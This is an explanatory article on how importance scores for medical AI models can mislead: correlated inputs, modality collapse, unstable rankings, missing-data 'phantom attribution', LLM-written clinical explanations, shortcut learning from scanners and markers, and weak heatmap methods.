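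If the analyst starts with the peptide instead, the peptide gets 95% and the remainder of the X-ray gets 5%. Nothing in the data favors either order, but the order in which patients receive the tests may be a reason to choose one, as it is for ablations. If one test always comes first, it can be given the credit for the shared information. A report that uses decorrelated scores should state the order and the reason for it.

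Another common approach is to delete correlated inputs before training. Biccari and colleagues removed inputs whose correlation with another exceeded a fixed limit, favouring the inputs most relevant to the outcomes. This makes the ranking easier to read but changes what a bar means. If the peptide stays and a second heart marker is removed, the peptide's bar includes information that both would have provided. The deleted marker may be just as good a predictor, so its absence from the ranking doesn't mean it is unimportant.

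Deletion can also remove a suppressor. In the sensor example, the two readings have a correlation of 0.71, and the movement sensor is unrelated to the outcome. A rule that deletes the less relevant input of any pair with a correlation above 0.7 would remove the movement sensor, and the model would then explain 50% of the variation instead of 100%. Developers should compare accuracy before and after any deletion.

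A less drastic option is to change how the model learns. Chen and colleagues repeated their gene experiment with an elastic net, a linear model whose training favours spreading weight over correlated inputs. The model spread its weight across correlated genes, so the marginal values divided the credit among them too. This makes the division less arbitrary without requiring an estimate of plausible values, but it works only for types of model that allow such control over training.

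### Reporting several scores together

Since each score leaves something out, Sarpong and Commey advise biomedical researchers to report several methods and examine where they disagree. For models built from decision trees, they recommend reporting marginal values by default and also discussing conditional values when inputs are correlated for a structural reason, for example because two columns derive from the same measurement. For the X-ray model, reporting both would show that the peptide has a marginal value of 0 and a conditional value of 0.45. The values differ because the model doesn't use the peptide level but gets much of the same information from the X-ray.

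For a whole data type, the solo gain and the drop-one loss together are more informative than another division of the prediction:

| Solo gain | Drop-one loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The data type carries information that the others lack |
| Large | Near zero | It overlaps with the others |
| Near zero | Large | It cancels noise in another input, or matters only in combination |
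| Near zero | Near zero | It adds nothing that this model can use |

Suppose imaging has a relative weight of 10% in a heart-failure model, with a large solo gain and almost no drop-one loss. The low weight probably means that the blood tests and drug records already contain most of what the X-ray shows. The hospital might manage without the X-ray for this prediction as long as it keeps collecting the other data. But the 10% would be a poor guide to the X-ray's value for a patient who arrives with no blood results or medication list, because the X-ray may then be the best information available.

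## Check whether the score holds when the model, the hospital or the available data change

An importance score describes one trained model, and another model trained on the same data can give a very different score. Gapp and colleagues trained four models on the same 3,677 pairs of chest X-rays and radiology reports. Each model processed the images with either a ResNet (a convolutional neural network) or a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image. It processed the text with either the language model Llama 2 or a simple network, each with its own fusion layer.

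| Image encoder + text encoder | Image : text | AUC, combined | AUC, text alone | AUC, image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet + simple network | 59 : 41 | 0.892 | 0.921 | 0.677 |
| ResNet + Llama 2 | 18 : 82 | 0.927 | 0.941 | 0.677 |
| Vision transformer + Llama 2 | 13 : 87 | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.629 |
| Vision transformer + simple network | 2 : 98 | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.629 |

The top and bottom models have nearly the same AUC, but the image's share is 59% in the top model and 2% in the bottom one. A team that had trained only one of them could have reported either that the X-ray matters more than the report or that it hardly matters, depending on which model it trained.

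A large image share didn't mean the model used the image well. The model with the 59% image share ranked patients less well than its text encoder did alone. The only model that beat its own text encoder had an image share of 13%. Text had a large advantage here because the reports describe the same X-rays, although the researchers had removed the names of the diagnoses.

Some of the spread may come from chance or from the scoring method. Gapp and colleagues report one result per architecture, so the effect of the architecture can't be separated from random variation between training runs. The image's share also depends on the size of the masks. The 59% comes from masking 196 image patches and single words, one at a time. In an appendix, Gapp and colleagues divided the image and the text into 16 parts each, which they call a balanced choice, and the image's share in the same model fell to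 24%. They did not repeat this for the other three models.

### Collapse onto one data type

The model with the 2% image share had collapsed, meaning it relied almost entirely on one data type. This probably did little harm, because its image encoder alone had an AUC of only 0.629. Collapse does more harm when the model ignores the better data type, as happened in another of the team's experiments. The team predicted time to relapse in 444 patients with head-and-neck cancer, using tumour outlines on CT and nine clinical items. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order.

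With a ResNet as the image encoder, the image-to-clinical split was 65:35 and the index was 0.705. With a vision transformer, the split was 0:100 and the index was 0.605. The vision transformer alone reached 0.678 and the clinical items alone only 0.572, so the combined model made no use of the more informative input. With only 89 test patients, these differences are uncertain, but the zero score for imaging was not evidence that the CT scans lacked information.

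Collapse can develop because the encoders learn from a shared error. In a model that adds up evidence on the log-odds scale, each encoder's training signal is proportional to the predicted probability minus the true outcome (1 or 0). If a patient has the disease and the starting prediction is 0.50, the error is 0.50 in size. If the text encoder learns quickly and raises the prediction to 0.98, the error shrinks to 0.02. The image encoder then gets one twenty-fifth of the original signal from this patient, so it may stop improving before it has learned to use the scan. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) summarises earlier work in which training favoured whichever data type the model learned fastest. It also cites theoretical analyses that attribute collapse to conflicts between the changes that different data types require.

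*UniMod* (2026) examines models that combine medical images with text. A conventionally trained model reached a training loss of 0.026, which is close to perfect, while the loss of its image branch stayed at 0.774. Predicting 50% for everyone on a yes/no diagnosis would give 0.693, so the image branch had apparently learned nothing useful. On a glaucoma dataset, encoders trained separately had AUCs of 0.814 for text and 0.734 for images. The combined model reached only 0.685 with text alone and 0.662 with images alone. *UniMod* proposes training each encoder to predict the diagnosis by itself, in addition to the joint prediction.

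According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), free-text notes are most often the dominant data type in medical models, and a model dominated by notes loses more performance when they are unavailable in practice. A hospital whose notes arrive hours after the scan should therefore check how the model performs without them.

*Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) defines collapse differently, as a model that uses one data type matching the accuracy of the multimodal model. That test can't distinguish collapse from overlap between data types. If an X-ray and a blood test carry the same information, the multimodal model may respond strongly to both, but a model using either one alone would be just as accurate. A clearer sign of collapse is a data type that has a high AUC alone but no effect on the multimodal model when masked.

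### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Even without collapse, many different models can fit the same data about equally well, often because the inputs are correlated. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports how often two inputs swapped places in the SHAP rankings of 50 decision-tree models trained on a breast cancer dataset. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped in 48% of comparisons, so a single model's ranking of them is about as informative as a coin toss. For three other pairs with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the rate was 28% to 42%. According to the paper, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable and complete when inputs are this closely correlated. The practical solution is to give up completeness and report such pairs as tied.

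Models that make the same predictions can assign different importance scores to their inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares such models and traces the differences in their SHAP values to the type of model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes similar results for cancer gene data, where different types of classifier reached similar accuracy with substantially different top-ranked genes.

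This leaves room for choosing a convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls the risk "explanation hackability" and measures it across all the models whose accuracy is close to the best:

hackability = 1 − (largest share of these models that agree on any one input being in the top k)

Suppose a team has 20 models with nearly equal accuracy. Creatinine ranks among the top three inputs in 14 of them, and no other input does so more often. The hackability is 1 − 14/20 = 0.30. A developer who didn't want creatinine in the top three could choose one of the other six models while losing almost no accuracy. The measure considers only the input that ranks in the top three most often, so the models could disagree about all the other inputs even if hackability were 0.

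How much it matters that a score varies between training runs depends on the claim. If a hospital buys a fixed model, the score can correctly describe what that model responds to, even if another training run would have given a different score. But a paper that goes from "imaging 57%" to a claim about the value of imaging is generalizing beyond one model, so it needs evidence from more than one. The score may also change whenever a vendor retrains the product.

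### Repeated training and bootstrap intervals

The simplest check is to retrain the model with different random starting values, as van de Beld and colleagues did 25 times for hip fractures. This shows how much the score depends on chance during training, but every run uses the same patients. Bootstrap resampling also varies the patients. The analyst draws a new training set of the same size at random, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst then retrains the model, recomputes the scores and repeats the process, often 100 times or more.

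The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval for a relative weight. Suppose imaging has a median weight of 57% and an interval from 34% to 76%. The team can say that this kind of model usually responds to imaging, but not that imaging contributes more than clinical data. The raw scores need intervals too, because a percentage can stay stable while the sum of the raw scores varies a lot.

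Most published checks test rankings of single inputs. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* retrained its model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded how often each input appeared in the top ten. A high percentage is good evidence of a stable ranking only if the model has many inputs. In a model with 12 inputs, a random ranking would put each one in the top ten 83% of the time.

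*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* sets stricter criteria. An input counts as stable if it ranks in the top ten in at least 90% of the samples, the standard deviation of its mean absolute SHAP value is below 30% of the average, and its effect has the same direction in at least 85% of samples. All five leading inputs passed easily. But the training data covered only 165 children, and the procedure calculates SHAP values for one selected model in each sample. Unless the team also retrains that model each time, the check measures how much the average score depends on the mix of patients, but not the larger uncertainty about which model the data support.

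### Intervals for the Shapley value of a data type

An average can also hide real differences between patients. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, estimate a range for each data type's contribution that depends on the patient's characteristics. They train a model on every combination of data types, using half of the development data. For each patient in the other half, they define the payoff of a combination S as the reduction in prediction error:

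v(S) = error with no data − error with S

Suppose a patient's squared error in predicting a cognitive score is 9 with no data, 5 with an amyloid scan, 4 with an MRI and 3 with both. The payoffs, or reductions in error from 9, are then 4 for amyloid, 5 for MRI and 6 for both. Amyloid reduces the error by 4 when added first and by 1 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The same calculation gives 3.5 for MRI.

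Calculating these values requires the true outcome, which nobody knows yet for a new patient. The method therefore estimates a low and a high quantile of the values among patients with similar characteristics, then adjusts them so that the interval between them contains the new patient's value with approximately the chosen probability. The models stay fixed throughout, so the interval describes how much a data type is likely to improve those models' prediction for this patient. A team would still need to repeat the training to find out whether another model would give similar values.

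Chandy and colleagues applied the method to 557 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort, to predict a cognitive score from MRI and two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease, amyloid and tau. The importance of tau and MRI was statistically significant for women, but none of the three predictors was significant for men. Importance also appeared to vary with genotype, diagnosis and education.

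The subgroup results are better treated as ideas to test. With 36 p-values, a few would be small by chance. A significant result in women and a non-significant one in men also doesn't show that the two groups differ. And the test uses smoothed estimates, computed as if all the calibration patients belonged to the subgroup. These vary less than real patients' values do, which can make p-values far too small. Because the test is one-sided, the p-values of 1.00 for tau and MRI in men indicate that the estimated contribution was clearly negative, not just non-significant, so adding these data tended to make the predictions worse.

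### Recomputing the score at another hospital

Some teams recompute SHAP values when they validate a model elsewhere. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* did so to check whether the model's reasoning carried over to independent populations. Recomputing the values can reveal that an input is missing at the new site or has a different range there. It can't show that the input still predicts the outcome, because SHAP values for a prediction don't use outcomes. If a faulty interface gave every patient someone else's creatinine result, the average absolute SHAP value of creatinine in a linear model would not change. Detecting the fault requires a score based on accuracy, such as permutation importance, which would fall to about zero.

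An importance score that is correct at one hospital can be useless at another if the two record the same drug under different codes. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) developed a model of acute kidney injury on 153,821 hospital stays and tested it at five other US health systems. The AUC for moderate or severe injury was 0.81 at the original site and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. The second most important input at the original site was a code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic. The other five systems also used vancomycin, but that code did not exist in their data because they recorded the drug under more general or more specific codes.

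Song and colleagues also refitted the model at each site, which shows whether the same inputs are informative there. Only six inputs were among the 100 most important at every site: creatinine, height, body mass index, age, a clotting test and haemoglobin. Even among these six, haemoglobin had opposite associations with kidney injury at two of the sites. Refitting sometimes helped a great deal, raising the AUC for any kidney injury from 0.71 to 0.83 at one site.

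A hospital can check for such problems before it has collected any outcomes. Song and colleagues measured how much the distributions of the 13 most important inputs differed between the original site and each new one, and this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the fall in AUC. The study had so few outside sites that the exact formula is unlikely to hold elsewhere, but comparing the top inputs one by one takes little work and would have exposed the missing vancomycin code immediately.

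### Credit for tests that nobody did

Missing data can affect the score even when the hospital and the model stay the same. Many models need a complete set of inputs, so the software fills each gap with a substitute, and an importance method may then give credit to the substitute. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution and measures it as a share of the total:

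phantom attribution = Σ |φₖ| over missing data types / Σ |φₖ| over all data types

Here φₖ is the Shapley value of data type k. Suppose a patient has had no amyloid scan and no genetic test. The Shapley values of the measured data are +0.20 for cognitive tests, +0.08 for MRI, −0.04 for spinal fluid and +0.02 for demographics. The values substituted for the missing data get +0.05 for the amyloid scan and −0.01 for the genotype. Ignoring signs, the substituted data account for 0.06 of a total of 0.40, so the phantom attribution is 15%.

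The study used 307 ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment and complete data, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov treated cognitive tests and demographics as always available, and masked the four costly data types (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype) in all 15 possible combinations. Because the real values were known, Kamalov could restore them and see how the prediction changed. The gaps are realistic, since half of the wider group of 763 participants had no amyloid PET.

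The study compared five ways of handling missing data and calculated the Shapley values against two baselines, an average patient and a sample of real patients:

| Handling of a missing data type | AUC with data missing | Phantom attribution, average-patient baseline | Phantom attribution, real-patient baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the training average | 0.881 | 0% | 18% |
| Average over 20 sets of values predicted from the other data | 0.892 | 21% | 23% |
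| Fill in the average and add a "missing" flag | 0.897 | 12% | 12% |
| Use a learned placeholder | 0.893 | 20% | 14% |
| Leave the data type out | 0.895 | 19% | 13% |

With real patients as the baseline, unmeasured data received 12% to 23% of the credit on average. The share was 5% to 10% with one data type missing and 28% to 45% with all four missing. Amyloid PET received the most credit, and restoring it changed the prediction most often. The AUCs were all similar and only slightly below the 0.91 to 0.92 that the models achieved with complete data, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

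### Why one method scored exactly zero

Filling in missing values with averages appears perfect under one baseline and rather poor under the other, although the model and its predictions are the same. A Shapley value compares the input with the baseline, so if the software fills in the average amyloid level and the baseline is also that average, the score must be zero for any model.

With real patients as the baseline, the score compares the prediction for an average amyloid level with the average prediction across many actual levels, and the two can differ. Suppose that, other things being equal, a model predicts a risk of 0.10 below a certain amyloid level and 0.60 above it, and that 40% of patients are above it. The average prediction is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.30. If the average amyloid level is just below the threshold, a patient without a scan is assigned that level and gets a prediction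 of 0.10. The unmeasured scan then has a score of 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 and would appear in the explanation as a reassuring finding.

Kamalov recommends using real patients as the baseline. This seems the better default, because a substitute value that happens to match the patient's own then can't hide the feature's effect. An attribution of zero can be an artifact of the baseline, so readers who see one should first ask which baseline was used.

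Kamalov had predicted that the placeholder and leave-out methods would give missing data little or no credit, since they invent no values, but they did worse than that. One explanation in the study is that the models respond to the absence itself, which can be informative when doctors or patients decide who has a test. That is true of ADNI as a whole, but the explanation is doubtful here because the models trained on participants with complete data and the masking was random, so there was no link between absence and outcome to learn. More probably, a model that receives no amyloid result relies more on the cognitive tests and MRI, and the Shapley calculation attributes that change to amyloid. If so, some phantom attribution reflects a sensible adjustment credited to the wrong input, which the study can't separate from credit for invented values.

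A display should not show clinicians a bar labelled "amyloid PET" for a patient who never had the scan. It could label the same bar "effect of missing PET", which would be accurate under all five methods.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Some systems pass the scores to a language model, which turns them into a short report for the clinician. Kamalov tested this with 40 of the participants and four language models. Three were open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They wrote 51,200 reports under four sets of instructions. Each cell below gives the pooled result for the open models, then the result for Claude:

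| Instructions | Missing data types acknowledged | Claims that cite unmeasured data as evidence | Correct statements about the value of a missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and a list of the observed data | 48% / 90% | 2.1% / 1.0% | 39% / 17% |
| Also name the missing data types | 88% / 88% | 0.1% / 0.01% | 27% / 6% |
| Fill in a fixed template | 85% / 95% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 41% / 82% |
| Template, with each claim checked | 84% / 95% | 0.2% / 0% | 69% / 99.9% |

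Naming the missing data in the prompt took little effort and worked well for the open models. It almost doubled the share of gaps mentioned in their reports and cut false evidence about twentyfold. But it also led the smaller models to sometimes report a test as missing when it was not. This happened in 3% of the open models' reports on patients with complete data, and never with the template, which has a field that can be set to "none".

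Statements about whether a missing test would change the assessment were much less reliable, and these are the ones most likely to influence what a doctor orders. Kamalov checked each statement by restoring the real result, and counted the assessment as changed if the predicted risk moved by at least 10 percentage points. The scores contain no information about the effect of a missing result, so the language models' statements were guesses. In 71% of the open models' statements, the test was expected to change the assessment. Across all the statements, restoring the real result did so in only 26% of cases. Claude's statements mostly predicted no change, and were wrong about some of the tests that did matter. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) compared the answers general image-and-text models predicted they would give from one input with the answers they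 gave when they received only that input. According to Kamalov, these models also overstated how well they could perform with the remaining input.

The improvement after checking depended on having the patient's real test result. The checking program compared each claim with the effect of restoring that result, returned any wrong claims and asked for a revision, up to three times. This check cannot be run for a patient who has never had the scan, because there is no result to restore. The 69% is also lower than the roughly 74% that a program would have scored on the open models' statements by always writing "this test would not change the assessment".

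Kamalov advises calculating such statements by running the model on hypothetical values, or leaving them out. For example, a report could give the predicted risk as 35% without PET, 22% if the scan were negative and 58% if it were positive. A language model then doesn't have to judge the value of the test, but the figures still describe the prediction model and may be wrong about the patient.

Checking did not fix reports that said a finding raised the risk when it lowered it, or the reverse. About 12% to 14% of the open models' claims about direction were wrong under every set of instructions. The checking program missed most of these errors because it recognised only 120 claims about direction in a sample where a language-model judge found 8,615. Of 50 reports by open models that a physician reviewed, 27 contained a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient. The physician confirmed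 annotations drafted by another language model, which is weaker evidence than an independent reading. Claude made two such errors in 4,228 claims, so this problem may shrink with better models.

Phantom attribution in the prediction model also made false evidence in the reports more likely. Kamalov reports that each unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds of false evidence, but one unit is the whole range from 0% to 100%. Going from the best method's 12% to the worst method's 23% would raise the odds by only about 8%, while each additional missing data type multiplied them by 2.4. It therefore makes sense to tell the language model what is missing first, and then to choose a better way of filling gaps.

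These results come from a small group of research volunteers, but the figures were similar for 60 participants whose data really were incomplete. The open models' outputs mentioned 44% of these participants' data gaps when the input did not flag them, compared with 50% when the same combinations of data were masked artificially.

### Models that skip missing inputs

*Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 354 papers on models for incomplete data. Some methods fill in the missing data with zeros, another patient's data or the output of a generative model, which can, for instance, produce an artificial PET scan from an MRI. Such a scan may improve the prediction, but all its patient-specific information comes from the MRI. Any importance assigned to PET because of this scan is therefore phantom attribution, however realistic the scan looks. Other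 methods change the model so that it accepts whatever data are available.

*MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) presents a design of the second type. The model keeps a running summary of the patient as a list of numbers. Each encoder in turn reads one data type and updates the summary, and the model can make a prediction after every step. If a data type is missing, the model skips its encoder and leaves the summary unchanged. A data type's contribution is the change in the prediction when its encoder runs, so a missing data type contributes exactly zero. The contribution of each data type that is present still depends on what the model read before it, as it does whenever inputs overlap.

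Swamy and colleagues tested MultiModN on 921 intensive-care patients with chest X-rays, time series, demographics and text. They compared it with a conventional model that joins all the encoders' lists and fills gaps with neutral values. In the training data, they removed one data type from up to 80% of the patients in only one of the two outcome groups, so that missing data predicted the diagnosis, and then reversed the pattern in the test data. The conventional model's AUC for an enlarged heart fell to 0.385, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned to treat missing data as a sign of the outcome. MultiModN's AUC fell by only about 10%.

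That small loss suggests that skipping gives only partial protection. An encoder trains only on the patients who have its data type. If most of those patients belong to one outcome group, the encoder can learn to push the prediction towards that group whenever it runs, regardless of the patient's data.

Ignoring gaps can also make predictions worse, because the reason data are missing may be related to the patient's risk. Doctors may not order advanced imaging for a patient with mild disease, so the absence of a scan can indicate lower risk at that hospital. A model with a "missing" flag can use this information and may predict better there. At a hospital whose scanner is out of service, the same model would assign a low risk to severely ill patients. Before choosing between the two designs, a hospital should find out why each data type is missing from its own records and test the model on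 patients with those gaps.

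## Ask what the imaging weight stands for

The imaging weight doesn't show what the model detected in the image, even if the patient had the scan and the weight barely changes when the developers retrain the model. Hasić and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicted a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from a chest X-ray, although the written report ruled one out. The image received 87% of the credit. When the researchers edited a tube out of the image, the prediction changed to fluid around the lung.

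A score of "imaging 57%" can reflect signs of disease, patient traits or traces of care. Most readers assume that the model has detected a sign of disease, such as a fracture line or a cloudy patch of lung. An X-ray also reveals the patient's approximate age, sex and build. These traits often predict the disease, but the record usually contains them already, so the imaging weight can include information that the hospital had without the image. Traces of care include the look of a particular scanner, a marker that a technician placed in the corner, or a tube, wire or pacemaker. These predict the outcome largely because a doctor had already suspected or treated an illness. A model that relies on them has learned a shortcut, meaning a signal that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not the disease sign the model is supposed to detect.

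### Hip fractures, patient traits and scanners

A model can do well without detecting the disease, as Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) found in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*. They trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, and tested them on another 5,970. From the image alone, the networks predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78. The networks also predicted five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

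To find out how much of the 0.78 came from the fractures themselves, the researchers kept the 207 test X-rays that showed one and varied the X-rays they compared them with:

| Comparison X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| From patients of similar age and the same sex | 0.76 |
| From patients similar on all five traits | 0.67 |
| Also similar on the hospital variables | 0.52 |

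An AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46–0.58) is no better than chance. The model had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and how the hospital handles them, but not what a fracture looks like. Matching on age and sex alone, as many studies do, would not have revealed this.

The study's ablation would also have missed this. Adding the image to a model with the patient and hospital data raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, which shows that the image adds information, but not that the information is a sign of the disease. The image may instead capture age, build or scanner settings in finer detail than the tabular data do.

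An image model that recognises the same traits can also lead a doctor to count them twice. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and old age triples the odds. An old patient's risk is then 8.5%. If the image model has learned only to recognise old age, its output triples the odds too. A doctor who treats the two as separate evidence multiplies the odds by nine and gets 22% instead of 8.5%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor by combining the image model's output with the patient data as if they were independent. The AUC was 0.84, better than with patient data alone (0.79) but worse than with a model trained on both together (0.86).

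Not every image model fails this way. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on an earlier hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, the AUC was 0.99 whether the comparisons were random or fully matched, although Badgeley's team had fewer variables to match on. Badgeley's own model was trained on only 572 fracture images, and each X-ray was shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, which may have erased fine fracture lines.

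### Pneumonia and the hospital

Recognising the hospital helps a model most when the disease is much more common at one site than at another. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

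Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any of them, gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A model trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images pooled from the two. But its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where recognising the hospital doesn't help. On images from Indiana its AUC was 0.815, no worse than the 0.725 and 0.756 that models trained at a single hospital reached there. Pooling the data therefore didn't harm the model, but 0.931 is too high an AUC to expect at a new hospital.

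Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by experiment. They drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

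As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model scored better in internal tests and worse elsewhere. Giving NIH the higher pneumonia rate had a similar effect. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the direction of the effect is clear.

The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

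### COVID-19 and the corner marker

Early in the pandemic, many teams took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and those of patients without it from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also trained models on a seemingly better dataset, with all images from one region of Spain, but the positive and negative images still came from separate collections.

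The two kinds of model had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own sources, but these fell to 0.76 and 0.70 when DeGrave and colleagues tested each kind on the other dataset. A gap remained when they used simpler networks, and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To identify the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues edited images. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the negative patient's predicted risk from about one in a million to 50%. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The positive patient's predicted risk stayed at about 99%, so the model did not rely on the marker alone. A second network, trained to make negative images look positive, changed the density of the lungs as well as the markers and image borders. Models can therefore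 learn genuine signs of disease from such data, but the researchers conclude that these signs accounted for only a minority of the performance.

### Newer models and the difference between available and used

Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, so many positive X-rays show one. A model that learns to recognise drains will miss untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites evidence of this shortcut in large public datasets and in models that learn by matching images to text. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), one of the concepts a model used most to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and electrocardiogram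 leads.

A model can use another disease as a shortcut. Many models learn to predict several diagnoses at once from the same reports, so they may treat one condition as evidence of another that often accompanies it. *RoentMod* (2025) tests for this by making realistic changes to real chest X-rays, and its results indicate that leading multi-diagnosis models may use shortcuts.

However, finding that an image reveals the scanner or the patient's sex doesn't prove that the disease prediction depends on it. The evidence that matters is how the disease prediction changes when that information is removed or no longer helps. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on UNI, a large pretrained encoder for tissue slides. Removing most of the hospital signal from its features lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC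 for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the disease prediction evidently didn't need the hospital signal. But in Badgeley's hip study, the fracture prediction collapsed once the patient and hospital variables no longer helped.

### Why a heatmap can't settle it

Heatmaps are meant to show which parts of an image a model used. They give each part an importance score and show the scores as colours over the scan. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) reviews the main methods. Occlusion is slow because the model must run again for every masked patch. Gradient methods are much faster, but their scores are less closely related to how the model's output changes when the image changes. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the pattern maps in the last convolutional layer, which usually makes its heatmaps coarse.

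A basic sanity check is to replace the trained network's weights with random numbers and redraw the map. The randomised network can't recognise the disease, so a map that explained the original prediction should change completely. If it looks the same, it mostly reflects the outlines in the picture. When Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, both known for crisp maps, failed because their maps barely changed when the team randomised the network's upper layers. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the model learned.

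Even a perfectly accurate map shows only where the important pixels are, not which property of them matters. If a hip model's map highlights the bone, the model may be responding to a fracture line or to the thin bone of an elderly patient. The location is even less informative when a shortcut covers the whole image. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A map can therefore highlight the lungs when the model is using scanner noise in that area. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) calls for methods that can find shortcuts invisible to humans.

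### Sixteen heatmap methods on brain scans

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested 16 heatmap methods on networks that grade brain tumours from MRI. The "modalities" are four types of MRI sequence, each showing different features of the tissue. They set two clinical requirements. A heatmap should accurately reflect what the model does (faithfulness), and its plausibility to a doctor should help to show whether the prediction is right.

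Most methods did fairly well at ranking whole sequences. The team compared the heat on each sequence with its Shapley value for accuracy, using zeros as the baseline. For the 13 methods that can produce a separate map for each sequence, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. Four sequences form six pairs, so a correlation of 0.67 means a method put five of the six pairs in the right order.

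To test whether the heat was also in the right place, Jin and colleagues proposed a score called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

MSFI = Σ φₘ × (heat inside the relevant region of m / all heat in m) / Σ φₘ

Here φₘ is the importance of sequence m, and the relevant region is usually the tumour. If one sequence has an importance of 0.8 and another 0.2, a map with 90% of its heat inside the tumour on the first sequence and 10% on the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With the percentages reversed, it scores 0.26. Because the formula divides by each sequence's own total, the score doesn't fall when a map places most of its heat on an unimportant sequence. A reader also needs the rank correlation to detect this.

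To test the methods against a known answer, the team generated artificial tumours whose shape matched the grade every time on contrast-enhanced T1 but only 70% of the time on FLAIR. When the two sequences contradicted each other, the trained model followed contrast-enhanced T1 in 99% of cases, so a faithful map should highlight the tumour on that sequence. Guided backpropagation had the highest average MSFI, at 0.49, followed by Guided Grad-CAM at 0.42. The other 14 methods scored 0.23 or less. The top two methods are also the ones that failed the randomisation check. Because the correct answer was the shape of a tumour, a method that mainly traces outlines would have an advantage.

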